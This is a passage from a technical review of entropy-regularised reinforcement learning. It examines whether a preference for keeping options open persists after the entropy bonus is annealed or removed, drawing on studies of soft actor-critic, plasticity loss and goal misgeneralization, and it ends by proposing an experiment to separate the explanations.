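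Jhaveri and colleagues point out a second obstacle, which is that the policy might not converge even if the joint distribution of visited states and actions did. For example, an agent might steer left and right in alternating strips of its state space that become ever thinner as the temperature falls. The joint distribution approaches an even mixture of left and right across the space, but the action at a given position keeps switching. The special structure of decision problems may rule this out, but Jhaveri and colleagues know of no proof.

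Soft values can also converge to less than the plain optimum. In one example, an action is any number between 0 and 1, and only exactly 0.5 earns a reward of 1. A uniform reference picks that number with probability zero, so the KL form of the soft value is 0 at every temperature. This problem disappears if actions close to the best one are nearly as good, as in most physical tasks.

The decoupling theorem extends to continuous actions if the reference policy gives the set of best actions at least some fixed positive probability in every state. This condition is demanding. Values with a single smooth peak violate it because their one best action has probability zero.

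Results on annealing in continuous settings mostly concern the return. In *Entropy Annealing for Policy Mirror Descent in Continuous Time and Space*, Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024) study the control of a randomly drifting process until it leaves a given region, using a continuous-time version of policy mirror descent, a relative of natural policy gradient. At a fixed temperature, the policy converges exponentially fast to the solution of the regularised problem. To solve the original, unregularised problem, they lower the temperature as the training time s increases. With finitely many actions, a temperature of 1/(s + 1) gives an error proportional to 1/S after training for time S. With general action spaces and some further conditions, a temperature of 1/√(s + 1) gives an error proportional to 1/√S, up to a logarithmic factor. These rates don't determine which of several optimal policies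 the agent approaches.

A simple calculation suggests that the preference between equal branches can survive here too. Let each step in a branch cost ka²/2, where a is the error in the agent's action and k measures how severely the branch punishes errors. The best return is zero whatever k is. If the errors can take any size, the soft value of one step is

α log ∫ exp(−ka²/2α) da = (α/2) log(2πα/k)

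A branch whose k is a quarter as large therefore gains (α/2) log 4 = α log 2 at each step, the same gain that a second equally good action gave in the finite example. At γ = 0.9, the agent enters this more forgiving branch with odds of 512 to 1 at every positive temperature. Whether something similar holds for continuous problems in general remains open.

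## How learned networks forget the bonus after it is removed

If training continues after α is set to zero, the network's value estimates still include the entropy bonus at first. Further updates gradually replace them with estimates based on task reward alone. The agent keeps preferring open options until the bonus left in its estimates is too small to change a decision.

### The ideal rate of forgetting

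If every stored value is too high by the same amount, one sweep of Bellman updates multiplies that excess by γ, because the rewards are correct and only the discounted next values are too high.

The earlier agent with two equally good actions at every step had an excess of 13.9 at α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. Once the bonus is removed, this excess halves in about 69 sweeps and falls to 1% in about 458. When the excess differs between states, the largest error still shrinks at least this fast, because the plain Bellman update is what Smirnova and Dohmatob call a γ-contraction. Each sweep reduces the largest difference between any two sets of values to at most γ times its previous size. The soft update has the same property (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026), so the bonus takes about as long to fade as it took to build up.

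An excess that is the same everywhere doesn't affect decisions. But at the earlier junction, only the wide branch has an excess, so a greedy agent keeps entering it until the excess falls below 0.1, the amount by which that branch is worse. The table shows how many sweeps this takes.

| α before removal | Sweeps at γ = 0.9 | Sweeps at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 581 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 421 |
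| 0.02 | 3 | 261 |

At γ = 0.99, dividing the original temperature by 25 only about halves the time needed to forget the bonus, because the number of sweeps depends on the logarithm of the excess.

A bonus from a single choice disappears much sooner. For the robot at the fork, one sweep lowers the value of going right from 1.21 back to 0.90. Even if each update closes only a tenth of the gap, the left turn has the higher value again after 11 updates.

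If the two branches have the same plain value, the excess shrinks but never reaches zero. With exact arithmetic, a greedy agent would keep entering the wide branch forever, much as the annealed agent favours it in the zero-temperature limit. In a real network, estimation errors eventually outweigh the difference.

### Why real networks are slower

Soft actor-critic (SAC) moves its target networks only 0.5% of the way towards the current critics at each update. Even if the critics match their targets perfectly, the equivalent of one sweep therefore takes about 200 updates. At γ = 0.99, a uniform excess takes about 14,000 updates to halve and about 92,000 to fall to 1% of its original size.

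The replay buffer stores transitions and task rewards but not the entropy bonus, which the algorithm recalculates from the current actor and the temperature α. Setting α to zero therefore removes the bonus from updates on old experience as well as new. However, the buffer has a limited size, so once the agent stops visiting a region, transitions from that region eventually drop out. The values there then change only as a side effect of updates elsewhere.

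### Lock-in through lost exploration

An agent that has stopped exploring can correct a value that is too high more easily than one that is too low. Suppose the plain values of entering the wide and narrow branches are 10 and 10.1, and the bonus has added 3.12 to the wide branch. The stored values are then 13.12 and 10.1. A greedy agent enters the wide branch, receives less reward than the stored value, and lowers its estimate towards 10. It switches to the narrow branch once the estimate falls below 10.1.

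With continuous actions, entropy can be negative, so the bonus might instead add nothing to the wide branch and subtract 3.12 from the narrow one, leaving stored values of 10 and 6.98. The gap between them is the same as before, but the wide branch's value is already correct, so further experience there doesn't change it. The agent never learns that the narrow branch is better unless it acts randomly or its buffer still holds transitions from that branch.

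A sudden drop in temperature also stops exploration because the policy divides old value differences by the new temperature. At the junction with γ = 0.9, the soft values learned at α = 0.5 differ by 3.02. If the temperature drops to 0.02 before the values have changed, the probability of entering the narrow branch falls from 0.2% to less than one in 10⁶⁵.

*Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that exploration can fail badly when an agent has no entropy term. Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani trained five actor-critic algorithms on 20 Atari games without an entropy term in the actor or the critic. When each round of training made one gradient step on the actor, the policies quickly lost their randomness, and every algorithm scored about zero on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. With ten steps per round, four of the algorithms kept more entropy and scored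 between 0.63 and 1.12. The updates in those four limit how far the policy moves in one round. The fifth, discrete SAC, has no such limit and still scored about zero.

These agents never received a bonus, so the experiment doesn't measure forgetting. It suggests that to make an agent unlearn the bonus, one should remove entropy from the critic first and leave it in the actor, so that the agent keeps exploring while its values change.

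### Training with and without entropy in the critic

The closest evidence on lingering effects comes from Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*. They compared three versions of SAC:

- Standard SAC has entropy in both the actor and the critic.
- SACLite keeps entropy in the actor's update but removes it from the critic's targets.
- SACZero keeps the bonus in the critic but subtracts its moving average, so that it averages about zero.

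The other settings were the same, and each version had nine runs per task. In most experiments the temperature started at 1 and SAC's automatic tuning then lowered it. Standard SAC therefore gradually removed the bonus during training, although Yu and colleagues designed the study to test whether the bonus helps.

The simplest task is a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 reward per step. An action is a number between −1 and 1, and only actions of at least 0.8 move the agent right. The run ends when the agent reaches the right end or after 50 steps.

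At α = 0.2, acting uniformly at random earns a bonus of 0.14 per step, which more than covers the penalty of 0.05. With the temperature fixed at 0.2, standard SAC made hardly any progress and its average value kept rising. SACLite and SACZero both learned the task. With automatic tuning, standard SAC eventually reached the end every time but needed more experience. Its values rose far above the true returns before falling to the correct level.

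The forgetting rate helps explain the delay. With γ = 0.99, staying on the chain forever is worth −5 without the bonus and about 8.9 with it, a difference of 13.9. Leaving directly is worth at least −0.2. If the bonus were removed after the values had fully inflated, staying would still look better than leaving for about 105 more sweeps. With SAC's usual target networks, that is roughly 21,000 updates, in an experiment that lasted 50,000 steps.

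### The robot that did the splits

Yu and colleagues found a more natural case in a simulated two-legged robot. The robot can earn a total reward of 300 for walking to the far end of a course. A fall subtracts 100 and ends the run, which otherwise lasts up to 1,600 time steps.

After 2 million training steps, a robot controlled by a standard SAC policy was doing the splits on the ground and not moving forward. This behaviour began just after 1 million steps, when most runs started to reach the time limit. The robot collected positive entropy bonuses until about 1.2 million steps, when the bonus faded. At 2 million steps the bonus was very small, but the policy was still recovering. SACLite and SACZero soon abandoned the same behaviour. Standard SAC's average score was still well below SACZero's after 5 million steps.

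The splits therefore lasted about 800,000 environment steps after most of the bonus was gone. The algorithm made only one update per 128 steps on this task, so this was only about 6,250 updates. The table shows the target-network calculation for the settings that Yu and colleagues give for three of their experiments.

| Task | Environment steps per update | Updates to halve a uniform excess | Environment steps to halve it | Length of training |
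|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 14,000 | 14,000 | 50,000 |
| Two-legged robot | 128 | 14,000 | 1.8 million | 5 million |
| Robot arm | 47.5 | 28,000 | 1.3 million | 10 million |

By this estimate, 73% of a uniform excess would have remained at 2 million steps, because the robot's networks had made only about 6,250 updates after the bonus faded. The estimate is rough because a neural network changes many values at once and may forget faster or more slowly. Still, ordinary unlearning could explain the delay without any lasting damage to the network. The penalty for falling may also have contributed, since a robot that can't yet walk well loses less by staying on the ground than by trying to walk.

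The robot's behaviour is also weak evidence that it preferred to have more options. Standard SAC gave it a bonus at every step until the run ended, so it got more reward by prolonging the run, however many options its posture left open. SACZero removes the average bonus for staying alive but still rewards states where the policy is more random than usual. The robot trained with SACZero didn't get stuck, which suggests that the reward for longer runs, rather than a wider choice of movements, kept the standard robot on the ground.

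### Tasks that don't end early

An infinite-horizon chain supports this explanation. When reaching the right end no longer stopped the run, all three versions learned to spend 47 of the 50 steps there, the maximum possible. Standard SAC's values still fluctuated, but its behaviour didn't get worse.

On harder tasks, the bonus hurt performance even when the agent couldn't change the length of the run. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach a point, push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and carry it. The arm received −1 at every step until it achieved the goal and 0 afterwards. Standard SAC did much worse than SACLite on the pushing and pick-up tasks.

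"Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?" gives two possible reasons why the bonus can hurt learning. The average bonus changes throughout training, so the values the critic must learn keep changing too. Alternatively, the bonus may favour the wrong states. SACZero subtracts the average bonus, which addresses only the first problem. It matched SACLite at pushing, so the changing average was probably the main problem there. It did worse than SACLite at sliding and picking up, which suggests that differences in the bonus between states also misled the agent in those tasks.

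The moving average can be large. At α = 1 and γ = 0.98, acting uniformly at random forever adds as much as 35 to the values for each dimension of the action. The algorithm rescaled the task rewards and limited them to between −1 and 1, so their discounted sum stays between −50 and 50. Starting at α = 0.1 brought SACZero closer to SACLite but didn't solve standard SAC's problem with pushing.

A lower starting temperature helped standard SAC on the two-legged robot and a lunar lander, but it made SACLite worse on a version of the walking task with obstacles and SACZero worse at car racing. These last two tasks apparently needed a lot of early exploration, which SACLite gets only from the actor's entropy term.

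The bonus mattered less on four standard locomotion tasks, where the three versions performed similarly. On eight tasks from another robot benchmark, SACLite did much better than standard SAC on three and about the same on the other five. When the agent also had to obey a safety constraint, standard SAC learned more slowly, and on two pushing tasks it still broke the constraint too often at the end of training.

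### Robustness without the bonus in the critic

Yu and colleagues also tested whether an agent needs soft values to cope with an unexpected obstacle. Their agents had to cross a square map from one corner to the opposite corner, avoiding two regions with penalties. After training, they added an L-shaped wall and kept sampling actions from the agents' policies. Over 500 test runs, standard SAC's average return was 9.46 and SACLite's was 9.68. The best possible return without the wall is about 10.3.

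Here, randomness in the actor was enough for the agent to find a way around. This weakens the case that Eysenbach and Levine's robust agents needed a critic that included future entropy in its value estimates. But the result covers only one simple map, and Yu and colleagues call their robustness evidence preliminary. The difference of 0.22 is too small to show that SACLite is more robust in general.

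A second test subtracted 0.1 × log π from the reward of each action, as in Eysenbach and Levine's worst-case reward. SACLite still did well, although it had never trained on that reward.

### Did the bonus do irreversible damage?

Yu and colleagues warn that the bonus may already have affected training "in an irreversible way" by the time the temperature becomes small. They also suggest that the policy may by then be stuck in a local optimum, with too little randomness left to escape. This lock-in mechanism, described above, is plausible.

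The clearest examples from Yu and colleagues nevertheless show recovery. Standard SAC eventually solved the chain with automatic tuning, and the two-legged robot eventually stopped doing the splits. The poor final scores on some other tasks could reflect permanent damage or slow learning that more training would have completed. The researchers didn't continue these runs until the scores stopped improving.

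A direct test would be to train an agent in a task with a wide and a narrow branch, set α to zero in the critic only, and record how often the agent enters each branch as training continues. Comparing it with a second agent that had never received the bonus would show how much of the preference came from the bonus. SACLite is close to that second agent, but Yu and colleagues measured scores and episode lengths, not choices between branches.

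### Later work on temperature schedules

Asad and colleagues extended SACLite's change to discrete actions, removing entropy from the critic but keeping it in the actor. This substantially improved discrete SAC across their 20 Atari games, with five runs per game. The modified version scored 0.92, compared with 0.78 for deep Q-learning.

In a smaller comparison, Asad and colleagues found that the versions with and without entropy in the critic both worked well when the temperature was fixed at a value carefully chosen for each game, but the version with entropy in the critic did badly when the temperature was tuned automatically. This suggests the same difficulty as in Yu and colleagues' pushing task, where the critic's learning target kept changing with the bonus. The result concerns learning while the bonus changes and doesn't show what agents prefer after it is removed.

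Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*, treat annealing as a physics problem. A physical system whose temperature changes too quickly lags behind the change and wastes energy. By analogy, an agent whose temperature changes quickly spends time following a policy that no longer suits its objective. Their method lowers the temperature slowly while rewards vary widely and faster once they vary less.

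Adamczyk and colleagues tested their new temperature schedule on a simulated humanoid. The usual automatic tuning lowered the temperature so quickly that the policy became almost deterministic, then raised it again, so the policy had to readjust. The new schedule lowered the temperature steadily, scored higher and varied less between runs. Because automatic tuning can raise the temperature again, an early loss of randomness needn't be permanent. Setting the temperature, α, to zero by hand removes that safeguard. The researchers measured performance on one task and didn't test for preferences left over from the bonus.

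### Critics carried over to a new objective

Removing the bonus changes the objective of a trained actor and critic. Moving from offline training on a fixed dataset to online training in the environment also changes it, and researchers have studied that move in more detail. Offline methods usually keep values low for actions that the data don't cover, which online SAC doesn't do.

de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, found that agents often get worse immediately after the switch and recover later. They examined the space of network weights between the offline agent and the agent it became after fine-tuning with SAC. In tasks where performance had dropped, networks partway along the straight line between the two earned less reward than either end. Real training doesn't follow a straight line, as they acknowledge, but a map of the actual training paths also showed them crossing a region of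 low reward.

Training can also erase learned behaviour quickly instead of leaving old preferences in place. In two of the paper's environments, online training did this even when the agents had started with enough data to learn optimal behaviour. An agent could likewise behave worse for a while after losing its entropy bonus, and testing it during that period would reveal little about its eventual preferences.

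De Lara and Shkurti's own offline method avoids this drop by adjusting the critic so that its slope with respect to the action resembles that of an optimal soft critic. Agents trained this way moved smoothly to online SAC in all six tasks, and also to TD3, which has no entropy bonus in its critic.

Recomputing only the critic has its own risk. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) reports that a re-evaluated critic may not match the policy it is supposed to guide, which can cause an irreversible decline in performance. This problem comes from errors in the new critic rather than lingering effects of the old objective.

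### Networks that stop learning

The forgetting calculation assumes that a network can still learn. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption can fail. They let a SAC agent collect 100 transitions, trained it on those alone for 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new transitions.

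In another experiment, an agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly. A fresh network that started with this agent's replay buffer learned quickly, so the experience was good enough to learn from and the old network had failed to use it.

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment on a simpler task, with 1,000 initial transitions and between 25,000 and 100,000 updates. The critic's values grew to extreme levels. Most agents could unlearn these values, but the more they had trained at the start, the longer this took. Others got stuck after their networks lost much of their ability to distinguish between situations. When Hussing and colleagues limited the size of the critic's internal features, even an agent with 100,000 initial updates began to learn immediately.

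Their account of the damage is more encouraging than Nikishin and colleagues' for someone who wants to remove an entropy bonus. The extreme values were errors that grew out of control, whereas soft values are finite and correct for the objective the agent was trained on. Inflation caused only by the bonus should therefore be easier to unlearn, if the network hasn't lost its ability to learn for other reasons. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists inactive neurons and growing network weights among those reasons.

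Nikishin and colleagues address this problem by resetting some or all of the network at intervals while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps, which raised its typical score on a set of robot tasks from 501 to 656. On a task it had already mastered, the agent regained its performance within a few thousand steps of each reset.

A reset with α = 0 would also erase any cached option value, because the buffer contains no bonuses from which the new critic could relearn it. The buffer would still contain more experience of the places the old agent preferred. Zhang and colleagues found that such data can be good enough when they trained a plain critic on a soft agent's experience.

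## Whether the preference for options carries over to new states and tasks

Once the entropy bonus is gone, further training corrects a network's values only through the states the agent visits. The two-legged robot eventually stopped doing the splits because it kept collecting experience of that posture. A deployed agent may meet states it never visited after the bonus ended, and its values there depend on how the network generalises from the states it did visit.

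### A correction that misses part of the error

While the entropy bonus is on, the critic's targets are higher in states with more good exits. If the network can detect exits, it learns to use their number to predict the targets. After the bonus ends, gradient descent fits the network to new targets. Many settings of the weights fit the visited states equally well but predict different values for other states.

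A small linear model illustrates the problem. It covers only the part of the critic's estimate that the bonus created:

estimate = b + w × (number of exits)

Here b is a bias shared by all states, and w is the weight on exits. Suppose training at α = 0.2 has produced b = 0 and w = 0.14. We then set α to zero, and after that the agent visits only states with one exit. The estimate for those states is 0.14, but the target is 0.

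In a state with one exit, b and w affect the estimate equally, so gradient descent lowers both by the same amount. It stops at b = −0.07 and w = 0.07, where the estimate is right for every visited state. The estimate for a new state with four exits is then −0.07 + 4 × 0.07 = 0.21, although the correct value is 0. A greedy agent would give up as much as 0.2 in reward to enter that state instead of one with a single exit.

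These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements. A deep network has far more weights and may not represent exits as a single number.

The remaining 0.21 can be derived by describing each state as the pair (1, number of exits). Every visited state is then (1, 1), so gradient descent can change the weights only in that direction. The new state, (1, 4), equals 2.5 × (1, 1) plus 1.5 × (−1, 1). Before the correction its estimate was 0.56, of which 0.35 came from the (1, 1) part and 0.21 from the perpendicular (−1, 1) part. Training removes the 0.35 and leaves the 0.21. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves the same effect in a model with learned features. Fine-tuning changes the features along directions that the training data span but not along perpendicular ones, and this uneven change can increase errors on unfamiliar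 data.

The size of the leftover depends on how strongly the network represents exits. If the signal for each exit is s times as strong as the signal for the bias, and each exit still added 0.14 before the bonus ended, a state with n exits keeps an excess of

0.14 × (n − 1) / (1 + s²)

With four exits, this is 0.04 at s = 3 and 0.38 at s = 1/3. Most of the correction goes to the feature when it is strong and to the bias when it is weak.

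The excess also depends on how varied the later training is. If the agent also visits some states with two exits, only b = w = 0 fits all the visited states, and the excess eventually disappears. But if only 2% of the visited states have two exits, the last part of the error shrinks about 200 times more slowly than the first, so an agent whose training stops early would still have most of that last part.

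### Old features in retrained networks

Annealing the temperature changes the critic's targets during training even though the task stays the same. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether temporary changes in training data have a lasting effect on a network. They first used CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, because it let them control the changes exactly. For the first 1,000 of 2,500 passes through the data, they withheld or mislabelled some of the pictures, gradually reducing the number affected to zero. The remaining 1,500 passes used complete and correct data. Final accuracy on the training pictures was almost the same as when the data had been complete and correct throughout, but accuracy on new pictures stayed considerably lower.

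Their explanation is that a network tends to reuse features it learned earlier ("legacy features") when they are good enough for the new data. To test this, they varied how useful the early features were. The network later recovered well when a simple classifier built on those features scored about 30%, but its final accuracy dropped markedly when the classifier scored about 60%. The number of exits may be one of these partly useful, harmful features, because it often carries some information about plain value. A network may therefore keep using it after the bonus ends.

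To fix this, Igl and colleagues train a fresh network to copy the old one's outputs on current training data. In the picture task, the copy generalised about as well as a network that had never been trained on faulty data. The remedy would also work in the linear example. If a fresh network started with both weights at zero and copied the corrected estimates for one-exit states, its targets would all be zero, so it would estimate zero for the four-exit state too.

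The evidence is less direct for reinforcement learning. Periodic copying improved PPO's average score on unfamiliar levels of several video games, and in one game, *Climber*, it did so without improving scores on the training levels. The agents already used weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update and would slowly remove the leftover in the linear example. But copying might help for other reasons, and none of these experiments added or removed an entropy bonus.

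Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to removing a reward. They used PPO to train agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a blue diamond, then trained them for another 3 million steps with a different goal, such as a red cross. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs of objects.

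The agent trained on the blue diamond and then the red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The pattern also held on average across the 96 agents that trained in two stages with no other objects in their mazes. If an old goal was dropped in the second stage, it did not appear in these agents' mazes during that stage, so they could not learn that reaching it no longer earned a reward.

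Brown and Young explain the results with a model that gives each agent a short list of feature values. Each stage of training changes the list by the smallest amount that brings the current goal's value up to 1/α, where α is the weight of an entropy term in the model. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear example. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn and that an agent trains on a red diamond and then on a red cross:

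| Feature | After the red diamond | After the red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5/α | 0.75/α |
| Diamond | 0.5/α | 0.5/α |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25/α |

The old shape ends up with twice the value of the new one because red already supplied half the value needed for the red cross. The real agent with this history also preferred red more strongly than before, and it preferred crosses much less strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

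With a learning rate fitted for each feature, the model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 88% of clear cases. A version that used only the latest goal was correct in 77%. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that ignored it was correct in 87%.

These agents preferred visible objects that had once brought the main reward. An entropy bonus is usually smaller than that reward, and a network has to infer its size from the layout of a place. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and kept PPO's entropy coefficient at 0.01 in both stages. Their result makes it plausible that agents retain a preference for options, but doesn't demonstrate that they do.

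### Proxies that outlast their use

Even when the reward stays the same, an agent can learn to pursue something that only accompanies the reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep their skills in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there. Its Keys and Chests experiment comes closest to a preference for options, because a key is useful only for what it lets the agent do later.

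In that maze the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Training on plain reward had led the agents to collect keys, and in the test mazes they still routinely went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour reduced their discounted return.

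In another experiment, based on the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it to a random place, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. Agents generalised much better when just 2% of their training levels had randomly placed coins. A few informative cases can therefore be enough, given sufficient training (200 million steps in these experiments), but they aren't always. In a maze where cheese lay somewhere within a region in the upper right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

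The CoinRun actor and critic also generalised differently, even though they shared the layers that process the image. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's values for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no detectable difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it.

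Soft actor-critic could have the same problem, since its actor learns from the critic only at states in the training data. In a new building, the critic might overvalue halls with many doors while the actor, which alone controls the robot, shows no preference for them. The reverse could also happen. In soft Q-learning with a finite set of actions, one network determines both the values and the choices, so the two can't disagree in this way.

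A later study, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), offers a useful way to measure such proxies. In one of its environments, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is a corner of the maze. The study scores each policy on whether it finds the cheese and, separately, on whether it reaches the corner, a score not used in training. When the cheese was not in the corner, the scores suggest that agents that missed the cheese could still reach the corner, so they had kept the ability to pursue a goal.

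The study's remedy is to concentrate training on levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible return. This could correct an agent that gives up reward to keep options open, but not a preference between two equally good branches, because either choice has zero regret.

### A robot that learned to run in any direction

In the soft Q-learning paper, Haarnoja and colleagues moved a maximum-entropy agent to new tasks while lowering its temperature. They first trained a simulated four-legged robot in an empty area at a temperature of 0.1, rewarding speed in any direction. The trained robot ran quickly in a randomly chosen direction.

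They then continued training in three other places:

- In a wide hallway, the reward was still speed, but walls blocked sideways movement.
- In a narrow hallway, the robot had to choose its direction more precisely, although it could use the walls to guide itself.
- In a U-shaped maze, the reward depended on the distance to a target, and the robot had to follow a curved path.

This second phase lasted 200 epochs. During the first 20, Haarnoja and colleagues lowered the temperature from 0.1 to 0.001, by about 21% per epoch, and also reduced the set of random inputs to the sampling network to a single input, which made the policy deterministic.

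The robots pretrained with a maximum-entropy objective learned faster than robots that started from scratch with the deterministic algorithm DDPG, based on average discounted return over ten runs per task. Pretraining with DDPG worked poorly because each robot had settled on one arbitrary direction, which was often wrong for the new task.

The experiment shows that a varied policy can be a useful starting point, but not that the robots kept a preference for states with many continuations. A robot that can already run in every direction needs only to drop the directions that don't work, so it would learn quickly in a hallway whether or not its critic overvalued open space. The robots also had little opportunity to learn to prefer some places over others in the empty area, since they could run in any direction from nearly everywhere.

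Another weakness of the comparison is that the faster robots differed from those trained from scratch in both pretraining and algorithm, and the published curves don't include soft Q-learning from scratch. The comparison with DDPG pretraining helps, but the algorithm differs there too.

A good starting point from pretraining needed both competent running and variety, so more randomness was not always better. Haarnoja and colleagues plotted the robot's paths at temperatures of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. As the temperature fell, speed had more influence on the robot's behavior and the robot covered more ground, but at 0.01 its paths were less varied.

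De Lara and Shkurti found smooth transitions after offline training, but they too measured return, which doesn't show whether a preference for options lasted.

### When extra options really help

If an agent trained with an entropy bonus heads for open rooms in a new building, the bonus may not be the reason. Optimal values computed without the bonus are also higher for such rooms when having options helps with the task.

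In one training environment, each exit is locked half the time, independently of the others. The agent can see which exits are open, and any open exit leads to a reward of 1, so a state with n exits has a plain value of 1 − 0.5ⁿ. In a second environment, every exit is always open, and the agent receives an entropy bonus with α = 0.2.

| Exits | Plain value, exits often locked | Soft value, exits always open |
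|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 1.28 |

In both environments, value rises with the number of exits, and each extra exit adds less than the one before. If both agents then move to a building where every exit is open, and the bonus is removed, every room has a plain value of 1 and extra exits are useless. Both agents may still prefer rooms with more exits. Their behaviour alone would not show which one had received the bonus.

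A network can overvalue exits even when nothing in its training rewarded them. Suppose a linear critic starts with both weights at zero and is trained only on states with one exit and a plain value of 1. Gradient descent splits the value equally between the weights, giving b = 0.5 and w = 0.5, so a new state with four exits gets a value of 2.5. With the same training, a network that started with the earlier leftover from the bonus would give that state 2.71. Only the difference of 0.21 comes from the bonus, and measuring it requires a comparison with an agent that never had the bonus.

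Another difficulty is that an idealised agent trained on task reward alone can also favour the branch with more options when two branches are equally good, as the zero-temperature results showed.

### A test that separates the explanations

A suitable experiment would use pairs of states with the same plain optimal value but different numbers of continuations, which are easy to arrange in small mazes. For example, an agent at a junction could reach the goal in four moves, either through a corridor or by crossing an open three-by-three room from corner to opposite corner. There are six shortest routes across the room but only one through the corridor. Without discounting, and counting only shortest routes, the room's soft value is higher by α log 6, or 0.36 at α = 0.2. The experimenter can confirm by exact calculation that the plain values are equal.

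Three groups of agents would train on these mazes:

- One has entropy in both the critic and the actor.
- One has entropy in the actor only.
- One has no entropy term and explores by taking a random action some fixed fraction of the time.

The actor-only group matters because random moves do less harm in the room, which alone may lead that group's critic to favour the room. Pooling the agents' experience in one replay buffer would stop differences in where they had been from affecting the result. The experimenter should also compare agents with the same average return, since a less skilful agent may choose the room only because it makes more mistakes.

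All the agents would then continue training with no bonus in the critic, some in mazes with both rooms and corridors and others in mazes with only corridors. At intervals, the experimenter would record the critic's values and the actor's most probable choices separately. The measurements should cover junctions the agents still visit, junctions they visited only while the bonus was on, and new ones. A new junction might offer a choice between a room of four squares by four, with 20 shortest paths between opposite corners, and a corridor that takes the same six moves.

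When options tie exactly, a tiny estimation error can decide which one an agent chooses, so a single agent's choice is weak evidence of a preference. If 20 independently trained agents had no common preference, 15 or more would choose the room only about 2% of the time. A better test adds a penalty for entering the room, marked by a sign that the agent has already learned to associate with that penalty. The experimenter raises the penalty until the agent switches to the corridor, and the penalty at that point measures the strength of the preference in units of reward.

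| Preference for the room after the bonus ends | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three groups, equally | Instrumental value, or the way networks of this kind generalise |
| Both groups with entropy, equally | Effects of a random actor |
| Only the group with entropy in the critic, at first everywhere and later nowhere | Cached option value that training corrects |
| Only the group with entropy in the critic, fading at visited junctions but not at new ones | Cached option value that carries over to new states |

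Instrumental value should be absent if the mazes are built correctly, but an agent might carry it over from earlier training elsewhere. The linear example predicts the pattern in the last row for agents that continue training only in corridors. For agents that continue training in mazes with both kinds of branch, it predicts that the preference also fades at new junctions.

No experiment described here tested all three groups of agents on paired states of this kind, though someone may have done so elsewhere.
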